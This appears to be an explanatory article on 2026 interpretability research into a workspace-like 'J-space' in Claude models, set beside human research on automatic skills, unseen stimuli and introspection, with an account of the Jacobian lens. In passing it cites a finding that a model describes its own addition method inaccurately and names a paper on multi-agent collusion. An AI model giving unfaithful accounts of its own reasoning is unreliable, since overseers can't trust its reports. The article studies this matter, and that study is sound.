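# Which computations a language model can report or reveal through a workspace-like subspace

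## Background: being represented, being used and being reportable

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported altering one component of a language model's internal state while it worked on a Spanish passage. When they asked what language the passage was in, the model answered "French". With the same alteration, it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

Both tasks need information about the language, but only the naming task depended on the component that the researchers altered. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues (2026) ran this and many related experiments for *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They worked mainly with their own company's Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked the key results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and ran some analyses on Opus 4.6. They claim that a small, constantly changing set of internal representations, each tied to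 a word, carries what the model can report, what it can keep active on instruction, and the unwritten intermediate steps of its reasoning. Much of the model's other processing, such as producing grammatical text or recalling a simple fact, goes on largely without this set, which they call the J-space after the Jacobian lens, the method used to find it.

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, contains three replies from outside experts whom Anthropic invited to respond. In one, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reports that he replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, whose parameters anyone can download. He accepts that the models have an internal store of this kind but is less sure of the finer details, which may not carry over to other models.

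### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Claude and Qwen are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words, word fragments or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a text, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software then picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Each run through the network is called a forward pass, and a long answer takes many.

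At each token position the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, called the residual stream. Before the first layer this vector encodes little more than which token stands at that position. The layers then revise it in a fixed order. Each layer reads the vector h and adds its own output Δ to it:

h(new) = h(old) + Δ

A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a block of artificial neurons called the MLP (multilayer perceptron) then computes on the vector at the current position. The vector's values on a particular input are its activation at that layer. Within one pass, information doesn't flow from late layers back to early ones, so the number of layers limits how many steps the model can compute in sequence before it outputs a token. Later passes can then use that token as input.

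The last step turns the vector into words. The model has a fixed matrix, the unembedding, with one row u(t) for each token t. After the final layer the model rescales the vector and takes its inner product with every row, which gives each token a score:

score(t) = u(t) · h(final)

The inner product is large when two vectors point the same way. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. This gives a ready-made translation from vectors into words at the top of the network. The Jacobian lens estimates the missing translation for the middle layers, where the remaining layers have yet to transform the vector.

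Interpretability researchers commonly assume that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of possible vectors. On this view, "basketball" is active at a position when the vector there has a large component along the basketball direction, and a researcher can raise or lower that component by simple arithmetic. One vector can contain many concept directions at once, and there can be more of these directions than the vector has numbers, provided only a few are strongly active at a time.

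Nanda's commentary gives the example of a model processing the text "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At "Jordan", early layers combine the information that the current token is "Jordan" and the previous one is "Michael". This combination serves as a key, and MLP blocks respond to it by adding what the model has stored about the man, including basketball and Chicago. Hardly any of this helps to predict the next word, and the model has no information yet that a question about sport is coming. Later, at "of", attention retrieves the basketball component and the model outputs "basketball".

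Nanda also offers a reason why the basketball direction should be the same in many contexts. Many circuits (groups of components that together do one job) can produce the concept and many others can use it, so a common format saves each pair from needing its own. But he adds that if only one other circuit ever uses what a circuit produces, the two don't need the common format. This is reasoning from first principles, as Nanda acknowledges, but it suggests one way a model could contain information that is used in one place and unavailable everywhere else.

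### Global workspace theory

The idea of looking for such a divide came from global workspace theory, a theory about brains that Bernard Baars set out in 1988. *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex* (2021) traces the name to artificial intelligence, where a global workspace was a short-lived memory through which many specialised programs could cooperate on a problem. In their commentary, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed the theory further, describe a brain with many specialised processors, such as those for vision, language and movement, which work fast, in parallel and largely in isolation, without awareness. In their account, a piece of information becomes conscious when the brain selects it and broadcasts it to all the processors, so that any of them can use it. Some of these processors produce speech, which is why people can report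 what is in the workspace. The workspace has a very small capacity, so contents compete to enter it. With Jean-Pierre Changeux, Dehaene and Naccache proposed that the broadcast depends on a network of neurons with long-range connections, densest in the prefrontal, parietal and high-level temporal cortex. The theory also predicts that well-practised operations can run in dedicated circuits without a broadcast. If two tasks use the same information, disturbing the workspace should therefore disrupt the one that requires a report or an unfamiliar combination, but not the routine one.

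The Spanish passage fits that prediction, but "automatic" has a specific meaning here. Gurnee and colleagues call a task automatic if the model can still do it when the J-space is interfered with, and they suggest that this independence could define automaticity in a language model. When applied to people, the word usually implies that a task is well practised or needs little deliberate control. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, describes continuing a passage as a skill that Claude has practised on enormous amounts of text. That is plausible because the model's initial training consists of predicting text, but the experiment did not vary the amount of practice.

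Consciousness researchers do not generally accept global workspace theory, and a transformer lacks some of the features it describes. In the brain, loops of activity sustain the workspace, but a forward pass has no loops. Gurnee and colleagues therefore claim that the model's workspace resembles the brain's in function but only partly in structure.

### Access and experience

The word "conscious" can mean two things here. The philosopher Ned Block distinguished them in 1995, and Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long explain the distinction in another of the commentaries. A state is access conscious if its content is available for reasoning and for the direct control of action, including speech. It is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is something it is like to taste coffee. Block complained that neuroscientists used verbal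 report as their test, and so measured access when they thought they were measuring experience. That test would miss any experiences that fade before people can report them.

Researchers disagree about whether the two ever actually occur separately. Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of something is just having it enter the workspace, and that a machine could do everything this involves. Butlin and his co-authors regard the Anthropic results as the most significant evidence of consciousness yet from research on the internal mechanisms of language models. But they remain highly uncertain about experience, because it might require a living body, a biological substrate or some detail of human brains that the theory takes for granted. In *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel answers the title question with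 an unqualified no.

Gurnee and colleagues take no position on experience, and Anthropic states that the experiments do not show that Claude can feel anything. The experiments concern only access, which is what information can do in a system. This makes the work tractable, because researchers can change the information and observe the effects. Access is also called "conscious access" or "cognitive access", and the second term has the advantage of not mentioning consciousness.

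### Four questions about one piece of information

Someone might say that a model "knows" that a passage is in Spanish, or that a line of text is 46 characters long. This could mean at least four things, and each needs a different test.

Saying that a model represents a passage's language could mean that the model encodes this information. To check, a researcher collects activations from many passages whose language she knows and fits a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the language from the activation vector. If the probe does well on new passages, the activations contain the information. This is a weak result because, as Gurnee and colleagues point out, a probe can recover information that the model encodes but never uses. Similarly, a doctor might read someone's age from an X-ray even though the skeleton doesn't use that information.

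It could mean that the information appears in a word readout. The Jacobian lens takes an activation and ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the activation disposes the model, on average across many contexts, to produce that token now or later. If "Spanish" is near the top, the concept is present in a form close to speech. Unlike a probe, the lens doesn't require guessing in advance what to look for. But it ranks only single tokens, so a concept whose name takes several tokens can be active and still be hard to recognise in the list. A word's absence from the top of the list is therefore weaker evidence than its presence there.

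The claim could instead be that the computation behind a particular answer uses this representation. Neither a probe nor a readout can establish that. Anthropic's summary compares an unused representation to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. Testing for use requires an intervention, such as replacing the "Spanish" component of the activation with an equal amount of "French" and checking whether the answer changes. This tests only one representation, and the model may carry the same information in another form. When Claude keeps writing Spanish after the swap, the sentence it is writing evidently still depends on the language through some route that the swap did not affect.

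Finally, the claim could be that the model can report the information when asked. This is in some ways the hardest claim to test, because the model might produce a correct answer by working it out afresh from the text, or from general knowledge of what is usually true in such cases. The answer counts as a report on an internal state only if that state helped cause it. Questions about a content ("what language is this?") also need to be distinguished from questions about a process ("how did you work that out?"), since a correct answer to the first doesn't guarantee a correct answer to the second.

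A yes to any one of these questions does not guarantee a yes to the next, as three cases show.

| What holds | What fails | Case | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model encodes the information | It appears in the word readout | Continuing a text of fixed width, Claude breaks its lines at roughly the right column, yet number words are missing from the readout | Gurnee and colleagues |
| The information appears in the readout | The computation uses that representation | "Spanish" ranks high while Claude continues a Spanish passage, yet swapping in "French" leaves the continuation in Spanish | Gurnee and colleagues |
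| The computation uses the information | The model can report it | Asked how it did an addition, a language model gives an account that has little to do with how it reached the sum | Dehaene and colleagues, citing earlier Anthropic work |

The addition case is the least secure of the three. It concerns a report about a process, and a model that misdescribes its method might still be able to name the intermediate quantities if asked. Dehaene and Naccache themselves say that the link between such failures and the J-space is not yet well documented.

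A model can use information that isn't readable as words. In the line-break case, the character count guides the line breaks but is missing from the readout. The questions therefore can't be ranked either, with a yes to each one harder to establish than a yes to the one before.

The answers also depend on the task. When the researchers asked Claude how long the line was, number words appeared in the readout and the model gave a count. They found the same with grammar. When the model only had to predict the next word of a passage, and that word had to be an adjective, it supplied one, but neither "adjective" nor its abbreviation appeared in the readout. When asked what part of speech would come next, it answered correctly, and adjective-related words appeared in the readout while it was still reading the same passage. Information absent from the readout during one task may therefore be reportable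 in another, so researchers can call information unreportable only after asking the model for it.

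## What people do without being able to report it

The evidence that people can act on information they can't report comes from two lines of research, which writers often treat as one. The first concerns practised skills. A typist may be unable to say where the letter G is, even though they can see the keyboard. The second concerns stimuli, such as a flashed word, that people say they never saw but that still affect what they do next. The two cases differ in whether people have practised the task and whether they report seeing the stimulus, so a finding about one doesn't automatically apply to the other.

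### Practice in a search task

Walter Schneider and Richard Shiffrin published the classic experiments on practice in two papers in 1977. At the start of each trial, a participant saw between one and four characters to look for, called the memory set. Then 20 frames flashed past one after another, each showing one to four characters, and the participant had to detect any member of the memory set. A member appeared on half of the trials. The researchers multiplied the size of the memory set by the number of characters in a frame to get the load. Someone looking for four characters in frames of two had a load of eight, because each frame contained eight possible matches to check.

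In the second paper, *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*, Shiffrin and Schneider (1977) give most weight to another variable, whether a target always stayed a target. Under consistent mapping, participants might look for digits among consonants on every trial, so a 7 was never a distractor. Under varied mapping, all the characters came from one category, and a J that was a target on one trial could be a distractor on the next. Load had a strong effect under varied mapping but almost none under consistent mapping, and even the hardest consistent condition was easier than the easiest varied one.

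To explain the varied results, the researchers fitted a model in which the participant makes one comparison at a time. The participant takes the first item in the memory set, compares it with every character in the frame, switches to the next item, and stops on finding a match. Each comparison and each switch takes time. At a load of eight, a frame with no target requires eight comparisons and three switches. If the frame lasts 200 milliseconds, each comparison can take at most 25 milliseconds, even if switching takes no time.

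Shiffrin and Schneider call this process controlled search. It takes a lot of attention, but people can set it up immediately and change it whenever the instructions change. They call the other process automatic detection. It checks everything in parallel and needs attention only when a target appears, but people acquire it slowly and then find it hard to alter or suppress.

Automatic detection doesn't seem to be just faster controlled search. In one experiment, some trials contained two targets. Under varied mapping, participants did better when the targets were identical, and worst when the second came one frame after the first. Under consistent mapping, they did better when the targets differed, and worst when both appeared at once. Speeding up a serial search would not obviously produce these differences.

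In the first experiments, the consistent condition used digits and letters, which participants already knew as separate categories, so the advantage might have come from the categories and not from the consistency. The next experiment used only consonants, with targets always from one half of the alphabet and distractors always from the other. Four new participants looked for four letters in frames of two. Over 1,500 trials, the proportion of targets they detected rose from just over 50% to about 90%, while false alarms fell from about 12% to about 3%. The researchers then cut the frame time from 200 to 120 milliseconds, and after another 600 trials the participants were detecting about 82% of targets. Shiffrin and Schneider estimate that controlled search would have needed 600 to 800 milliseconds a frame to do as well.

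Then the researchers swapped the two sets of letters and told the participants so. The detection rate fell well below its level on the first day, and participants needed about 2,100 trials to reach 90%, up from about 900 before the swap. Although they knew the new rule, their attention kept going to the old targets.

The participants' descriptions changed along with their performance. All four said they rehearsed the memory set, with effort, for about the first 600 trials and then only glanced at it. When the letters swapped roles, they tried various methods and eventually went back to rehearsing, which again faded after about a week. Reports from four people who knew what the study was about can't establish the timing very precisely, but they fit the other data.

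The participants most likely stopped rehearsing because another method had replaced rehearsal, not because the rehearsal had become unconscious. Under consistent mapping, any of the nine letters in the target half of the alphabet was a target whenever it appeared, so someone who had learned to respond to all nine could ignore which four were on the list and didn't need to rehearse them. When people stop reporting a process after practice, they may have lost access to it, or the process may have stopped.

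### Remembering the answer instead of working it out

*Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* (Logan, 1988) proposes a theory of this kind of replacement. Logan calls performance automatic when a person retrieves a past solution from memory in a single step. A beginner has to work the solution out by a general method, which Logan calls an algorithm. Each time a person attends to a problem, memory stores a separate record of the encounter, called an instance, and attending to the same problem later retrieves the stored instances. For example, children first add small numbers by counting and later know the sums by heart, though they can still count if they want to.

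During practice the algorithm and memory both work on the problem, and the person can use whichever produces an answer first. More stored instances make it more likely that at least one comes back quickly, so response times fall, but each new instance helps less than the one before. Logan's theory therefore predicts a curve that psychologists had already found in nearly every skill they had studied, from rolling cigars to proving theorems:

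RT = a + b × N^(−c)

Here RT is the response time after N rounds of practice, a is the lower limit on response time, b is the most time that practice can save, and c is the rate of learning. The theory also predicts that the standard deviation of response times shrinks with the same exponent c. Competing theories made no prediction about the standard deviation.

Logan tested this with alphabet arithmetic, which almost nobody has practised. Participants judged whether equations such as A + 2 = C were true. They said that they counted through the alphabet one letter at a time, and their response times were consistent with this, since each extra count typically added 400 to 500 milliseconds to a base of about a second. Each participant then practised 80 problems built from ten letters, repeating each problem 72 times over 12 sessions.

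For true equations that added 2, Logan's fitted curve gives a response time of 384 + 2,052N^−0.317 milliseconds at the Nth presentation. That is 2,436 milliseconds at the first presentation, 1,373 at the tenth and 913 at the seventy-second. Response time therefore falls by more than a second over the first nine repetitions and by less than half a second over the next 62.

By the twelfth session, adding 5 took hardly longer than adding 2, so the participants had evidently stopped counting. In a thirteenth session, they worked with letters from the half of the alphabet they hadn't practised, and the time per count rose back to about 400 milliseconds. Practice had taught them the answers to particular problems, since general skill at counting should have made them faster with the new letters too.

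The equations that added 5 didn't fit a single curve. Learning sped up abruptly around the twenty-fourth presentation, and many participants said they had started memorising these problems on purpose because they were the hardest. Logan had done the same when he tried out the experiment, remembering G + 5 = L by his own name, Gordon Logan. So people had deliberately memorised, and could describe memorising, some of the answers they later retrieved automatically, in one step.

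Psychologist Timothy Rickard also studied the shift from calculation to memory, using two tasks that resembled arithmetic. His participants relied entirely on memory by about the sixtieth exposure to each problem, and their learning was again highly specific to the problems they had practised. But the power law held only when he analysed calculated and remembered answers separately, not for the data as a whole. Rickard concluded that the results count against instance theory and favour a rival theory with a separate curve for each strategy. In both theories, people end up using a different method from the one they started with.

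By contrast, people in another of Logan's experiments could report how often they had seen something even when the repetition did less to speed up their responses. Participants saw words and nonwords up to 16 times. Some made the same judgement each time, such as whether the string was a word. Others alternated between that judgement and whether they could pronounce the string. Among those who began by judging words, repetition saved less time for the people who alternated. When Logan later asked everyone how often each string had appeared, the people who had alternated were just as accurate as the others, or slightly more so.

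The word "automatic" usually covers several properties at once. Logan's list includes being fast, effortless, hard to stop, stereotyped and unavailable to awareness. Psychologists commonly explained all of these by saying that automatic processing needs no attention, but the evidence for that was already mixed in 1988. Reading is extremely well practised, but in experiments its effects still depended on where people directed their attention and what they were trying to do. In the Stroop effect, people are slower to name the colour of ink if the letters spell the name of another colour, so reading the word seems unavoidable. Logan describes a version by Daniel Kahneman and Avishai Henik in which people saw two words, such as MOST and BLUE, with one in red and the other in black, and had to name the colour of the coloured word. BLUE interfered much more when it was the red word than when it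 was the black word beside it. Other researchers eliminated priming, the effect of one word on the response to a related word, by having people search the first word for a letter instead of reading it.

### What typists know about the keyboard

Typing is a good test of whether people can report knowledge they use, because there is a right answer. According to Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to ‘let your fingers do the walking’* (2013), 100 students and local residents typed an average of 72 words a minute with 94% accuracy. They then had 80 seconds to fill in the letters on a blank keyboard, and got an average of 15 right.

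Fifteen out of 26 is well above chance, since someone who placed the letters at random, one to a key, would get one right on average. When the researchers asked about one specific key at a time, accuracy rose to 79%, or about 20 or 21 letters. The typists therefore knew some of the letLocations they had missed on the blank keyboard but didn't recall them unprompted. *What skilled typists don’t know about the QWERTY keyboard* (Snyder, Ashitaka and colleagues, 2013), the full account of the research, reports that typists also performed poorly when they only had to recognise the correct location.

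Typists are also poor at estimating the distance and angle between two keys, which suggests that they don't have an accurate mental map of the keyboard. They may instead store the key locations in a form that is useful for guiding their fingers and not much else.

Typists seem to be no better at reporting a keyboard's layout when they have just learned it than after years of practice. On the standard theory of skill learning, they would know the layout at first and forget it as typing became automatic, because people begin by attending to each action and lose awareness of the details as they improve. Snyder and colleagues tested this by having skilled typists learn the Dvorak keyboard, which has the letters in different places. Twenty-four of them completed a touch-typing tutorial and then filled in a blank Dvorak keyboard. They placed 17 letters correctly, about as many as they could place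 on a QWERTY keyboard, although they had used Dvorak for around two hours and QWERTY for around 12 years.

The beginners didn't have this knowledge either, so the experienced typists had apparently not lost it through years of practice. Gordon Logan, who supervised the study, concluded that typists can't describe the layout because they never learned it consciously. That may not be true of all typists. These beginners could already touch-type, and they learned the new layout by typing through a tutorial. Logan remembers a class in which memorising the keyboard was one of the first assignments, whereas Vanderbilt University notes that people now often learn typing informally, by trial and error, when they are very young. People who had memorised a chart first might well have placed more letters, and might have forgotten some of them later.

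In the search experiment, practice changed how participants did the task, and their descriptions changed with it. In the typing study, by contrast, the skilled typists' inability to describe the layout well doesn't seem to have resulted from how much they had practiced.

### Stimuli that people say they did not see

Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, their commentary on the Anthropic paper, summarise the workspace theory's account of what happens when someone fails to see something. A subliminal stimulus, one too weak or brief to notice, sets off a wave of activity in specialised circuits that soon dies away, whereas a stimulus that a person sees goes on to produce widespread and lasting activity. The initial wave can still have effects. In 1998, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues published a brain-imaging study of unconscious semantic priming,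 in which the meaning of an item that people don't consciously see affects how they respond to a later one.

People also miss things that are clearly visible. In inattentional blindness, someone busy with one task fails to see something else, such as a person walking past in a gorilla suit. The image is strong enough to be seen, but on the workspace account, other content is occupying the workspace. When two tasks compete, a second stimulus may also reach awareness hundreds of milliseconds late. In blindsight, people with damage to the visual cortex respond correctly to some things in a part of their visual field where they say they see nothing.

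All of this evidence depends on people saying that they saw nothing, and the trouble is that "I didn't see it" can mean different things. The person may have had no conscious impression at all, or may have had a faint one and not been confident enough to mention it. Signal detection theory, a standard method in perception research, separates what people can tell apart from how willing they are to say yes. It compares the hit rate, H, with the false alarm rate, F:

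d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A d′ of zero means the person can't tell the stimulus from its absence. In the first 60 trials of the letter search, participants had a hit rate of 56% and a false alarm rate of 13%, which gives a d′ of about 1.3. The later rates of 90% and 3% give about 3.2, so the participants had become better at detecting targets, not just more willing to say they saw one.

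The same calculation shows how a cautious observer can look like someone with unconscious perception. Suppose that a faint flash gives an observer a d′ of 1.5, and that she says "I saw it" only when she is nearly certain, so that she makes a false alarm on just 1% of the trials without a flash. She will then report only about 20% of the real flashes. But if she has to choose which of two intervals contained a flash, she will be right about 86% of the time with the same evidence, well above the 50% expected by chance. Her caution can explain this difference without unconscious perception, because it reduces how often she reports a flash but doesn't affect which interval she picks.

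Experimenters could respond by treating people as unaware only if their forced guesses are at chance. But this assumes that any successful guess involves awareness, which blindsight calls into question. Someone with blindsight would count as aware of the stimulus because he guessed well, whatever he said about his experience. Relying on guesses therefore risks counting unconscious processing as awareness, while relying on reports risks missing faint awareness, and collecting more data doesn't settle which criterion to use.

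### Avoiding a word as a test of awareness

One way around this is to test what the person can deliberately do with the stimulus. The inclusion and exclusion tasks, which Dehaene and Naccache trace to Larry Jacoby's 1991 work, set deliberate control against automatic influence. If a word comes to mind automatically, a person who knows where it came from can decide not to use it.

Suppose an experimenter flashes the word "table", then shows the letters "tab" and asks the participant to complete them to make a five-letter word. Under the inclusion instruction, the participant should use the flashed word if possible, and otherwise the first word that comes to mind. Under the exclusion instruction, the participant can use any word except the flashed one, such as "taboo". Suppose also that 20% of people write "table" when no word is flashed.

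Let C be the probability that the participant sees the word well enough to control the response, and A the probability that the word comes to mind automatically when this doesn't happen. In the inclusion task the participant can produce "table" either way. In the exclusion task the participant produces it only if automatic influence operates without control:

Inclusion: I = C + (1 − C) × A

Exclusion: E = (1 − C) × A

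Subtracting the second equation from the first gives C = I − E, and then A = E / (1 − C). The following numbers are invented to show how this works.

| | Brief flash | Longer flash |
|---|---|---|
| Writes "table" when told to use it (I) | 44% | 76% |
| Writes "table" when told to avoid it (E) | 36% | 16% |
| Estimated control (C) | 8% | 60% |
| Estimated automatic influence (A) | 39% | 40% |

With the brief flash, participants who are trying to avoid "table" write it 36% of the time, compared with 20% without a flash. The flash makes them more likely to give the answer they are trying to avoid, which is hard to explain if they saw the word clearly and followed the instruction. With the longer flash, the error rate drops to 16%, below the rate without a flash. The estimated automatic influence hardly changes between the two flashes, and the difference in error rates comes almost entirely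 from control.

This is better than asking people what they saw, because a participant gains nothing by understating it. But the equations assume that control and automatic influence are independent. If the words that people see best are also the ones that come to mind most easily, the estimates will be wrong. A participant may also glimpse something like "table" and write it despite being unsure. If that explains 10 of the 36 errors in every 100 exclusion trials with the brief flash, then participants had some awareness of the word on at least 18% of trials, and the formula's 8% is too low. The task measures awareness that is good enough to act on. This is close to "access" in global workspace theory, but it may leave out fainter experiences.

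Researchers have used exclusion tasks in cases where an ordinary report is especially hard to interpret. In 2008, Navindra Persaud and Alan Cowey concluded from one such task that blindsight is unlike normal conscious vision. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a version of the task in which it had to avoid naming an implied concept.

### Sequences and delays

Dehaene and Naccache suggest that processing without awareness handles relations between neighbouring events much better than patterns that extend over time. They describe a test in which people hear or see short sequences, such as four identical items followed by a different one (AAAAB). Based on the local transitions, the B is surprising, because A has always followed A until then. But if AAAAB is repeated many times, someone who has learned the whole pattern expects the B and is surprised by a fifth A.

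The brain registers the local surprise even during sleep and coma, but according to Dehaene and Naccache, learning the whole pattern depends on consciousness. An advantage of this test is that nobody has to describe the sequence. However, sleep and coma also change much else in the brain, so the absence of a response to the whole pattern in those states doesn't by itself show that awareness of the pattern produces that response.

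Conditioning gives a similar contrast with simpler stimuli. If a tone overlaps with a puff of air to the eye, a person can learn to blink at the tone without consciously noticing how the two are related. According to Dehaene and Naccache's account of the evidence, learning requires conscious access when the tone ends one or two seconds before the puff. On their theory, this is because the brain needs the workspace to keep information about the tone active across the gap. Various animals also learn in both conditions, so the gap might serve as a test of access for creatures that can't report anything. This would assume that the link between delay and awareness in people also holds in those species.

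Dehaene and Naccache count recognising faces and parsing sentences among the processes that can run without awareness. Both are complex, so the two earlier results don't mean that everything complex needs awareness. Whether a task is routine for the brain seems to matter more than its complexity.

### Explaining one's own behaviour

Most of the experiments so far asked people about content, such as whether a word appeared or where a letter goes. When the question is about a process, people can answer fluently and still be wrong. Dehaene and Naccache say there are many well-documented cases of people inventing interpretations of their own mental processes. One example they give is choice blindness, in which people don't notice that the outcome of a simple decision isn't the one they intended. Someone who doesn't notice the mismatch can hardly give a reliable account of why they made their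 choice.

Another of their examples is a size illusion, which involves neither practice nor an unseen stimulus. A disc can look larger than it is because of the circles around it, but a person reaching for it may open their hand to fit its true size. If asked how big the disc is, they would give the illusory size. The brain has the right information and uses it for grasping, but the report is based on different information. This is fairly close in form to Claude's Spanish passage, except that nobody swapped anything in the person's brain, so researchers have to infer the separate routes from the mismatch between grasp and report.

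But people are sometimes right about how they do things. Dehaene and Naccache accept that genuine introspection exists but, citing Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, say it is largely limited to slow computations that people carry out one step at a time. The practice experiments support this. Logan's participants said they counted through the alphabet, and their response times rose with each count. They also said they had begun to memorise the problems that added 5, and the learning curve changed. Shiffrin and Schneider's participants said they rehearsed the letters at a stage when their detection rate matched that of people doing controlled search.

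A likely reason is that a slow, serial method leaves something to report at each step. A person who works out E + 5 by counting has F, G, H, I and J in mind one after another, and can report counting because they remember those letters. A person who retrieves the answer in one step has only J in mind. If asked how they got it, they can say "I just knew", which is accurate but uninformative, or make up a plausible story about counting. On this view, even people who describe the process correctly are inferring it from the series of contents they observed. Someone with no intermediate contents has to rely on general knowledge of how people solve such problems, which will often produce a reasonable but false answer.

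### When people have nothing to report

When a person can't report something, the workspace may still have played a part, because the person may have been aware of it and then forgotten. Logan gives the example of making coffee while thinking about something else and then not knowing whether two or three scoops have gone into the pot. The person may not have been aware of the scoops, or may have been briefly aware of each one without keeping count. An experimenter who asks at the end can't tell which happened, and asking after every scoop would change the task by drawing attention to the scoops.

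A practised task can also involve the workspace at some moments and not at others. Automatic detection, as Shiffrin and Schneider define it, demands attention when a target appears. Their practised participants may have searched the frames without deliberate effort, but they knew when they had found a target and responded as instructed. Their inability to report the search therefore doesn't show that the whole task was unconscious.

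With consistent practice, people need less deliberate control and can often say less about how they do a task. To show that the task doesn't involve the workspace, a researcher would need to disturb the workspace and find that people could still do the task. Researchers mostly have to approximate this by giving participants a second task or testing them while they sleep, and both methods disturb much more than one piece of information. The direct method would be to swap one conscious content for another, which Dehaene and Naccache call "a dream for neuroscientists".

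## How the Jacobian lens reads words from inner layers

Researchers have to find a concept in a language model's activations before they can swap it for another. They can inspect every number in the model's residual stream, but a person can't interpret the thousands of numbers from a middle layer just by reading them. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, translates these numbers into words by calculating how small changes to them would affect what the model goes on to write.

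### From a small change to a list of words

Take the vector h that the model keeps at layer ℓ and position i in a text. Add a tiny vector δ to it and let the remaining layers run as usual. The final vector at position i shifts a little, and because attention carries information forward, the final vectors at later positions shift too. If δ is small enough, each shift is almost exactly proportional to it:

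change in h(final) at position j ≈ J(i, j) δ, where j is i or any later position

The matrix J(i, j) is the Jacobian. Each entry is the rate at which one number in the final vector changes as one number in the middle vector increases. The approximation is first-order, so it ignores how these rates change as δ grows. Multiplying the shift by the unembedding matrix gives its effect on every token's score.

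A single Jacobian describes a single text. Gurnee and colleagues therefore compute Jacobians for 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text like the model's training data. They average over every position i, every position j from i onwards, and every sequence. This leaves one square matrix for each layer, J_ℓ, which they can apply to any activation at that layer:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

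Here W_U is the unembedding matrix and "norm" is the rescaling the model always applies before its output. In effect, one matrix multiplication replaces all the remaining layers. Sorting the results gives a ranked list of tokens.

For example, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply", and it only counted to five. While it counted, the lens ranked "thoughts", "consciousness", "halfway" and "done" highly, though the last two were in neither the prompt nor the output. In the last few layers, the lens instead ranked the model's next token highest.

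The same calculation gives each token w its own direction at each layer, the J-lens vector:

v(w) = J_ℓᵀ u(w)

Here u(w) is the token's row in the unembedding matrix. Apart from the rescaling, the lens score of w is the inner product of v(w) and h. As *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains, a small change to h along v(w) raises the score of w more, on average across contexts, than a change of the same size in any other direction.

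But to read an activation, the researchers apply the matrix to the whole vector, not just to a small change. This assumes that the effect is proportional to the activation all the way up from zero, which isn't true of a network with nonlinear layers. The derivation therefore can't guarantee that the word list is accurate, so the researchers have to check it by experiment.

Software computes the matrix by backpropagation, the procedure that also trains these networks. This gives exact derivatives without perturbing anything, and takes one backward pass per sequence for each number in the final vector. In the tests described below, the J-lens beat two older lenses with as few as ten sequences, and more data brought only modest gains. Nanda considers fitting a lens this way practical even for the largest models. For a residual stream of 5,000 numbers, ten sequences would take 50,000 backward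 passes over short texts. Outside groups have also fitted lenses, and *Silent Dissent* (2026) uses one fitted to a Gemma model on 100 sequences of Wikipedia text.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested variations of the method. On Sonnet 4.5 they normally stop at the second-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise. Using medians instead of means, or holding the attention pattern fixed, made little difference.

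### Why the average matters

Suppose that a researcher slightly increases the "France" component of an activation in four different texts, and records how much the score of each word rises. These numbers are invented:

| Text | "France" | "Paris" | "euro" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question about the capital | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| A question about the currency | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| A sentence about to name the country | 9 | 0 | 0 |
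| A travel article that names it again later | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 5 | 2.5 | 2.25 |

In the first text, the model uses the country to look up a capital, so a lens made from that text alone would translate the France direction as "Paris". In the average, "France" comes first because its score rises in every text, whereas the other words' scores depend on the question in each text. Dehaene and Naccache call this averaging the conceptual heart of the method. It separates a general disposition to say a word from effects that occur in only one context.

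The separation isn't perfect, since "Paris" still has an average of 2.5. If "Paris" appears in a word list, the model may have worked out the capital, or it may only be representing the country. Averaging can also hide a direction that affects a word only in rare circumstances, because its average effect will be close to zero. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a compromise that sorts the activations at each layer into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and takes a weighted combination of the eight matrices.

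Including later positions is important. In the Michael Jordan example, "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word after the name but may well come up soon. Nanda points out that versions of the J-lens restricted to the current position scored only slightly better than the older logit lens in Anthropic's tests, so most of the measured advantage comes from including later positions. Gurnee and colleagues told him that even the restricted version gives visibly better lists in earlier layers, which these tests capture poorly.

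*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) describes verbalizable information as what a model does not output but could if asked. The Jacobian lens formula is meant to capture this, but it measures influence on later words in ordinary text, without asking the model anything.

### What the J-space is

Each layer has one J-lens vector for every token in the vocabulary. The open models in *Silent Dissent* have vocabularies of 128,256 to 262,144 tokens, whereas a residual stream typically has only thousands of dimensions. With so many vectors pointing in different directions, some combination of them can usually produce any activation, so testing whether an activation is such a combination would be uninformative.

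Gurnee and colleagues get a smaller set by adding two restrictions. A combination can use only a few J-lens vectors, at most k of them, and the amounts can't be negative:

a₁v(w₁) + a₂v(w₂) + … + a_k v(w_k), with every a ≥ 0

The J-space at a layer is the set of all sums of k J-lens vectors with nonnegative weights. For any choice of k tokens, these sums form a cone. With two tokens, the cone is the flat wedge between their two vectors. The J-space is the union of the cones for every choice of tokens. The researchers usually set k no higher than 25, because they found about that many J-lens vectors meaningfully active at once. If k is 25 and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are nearly 10^100 cones.

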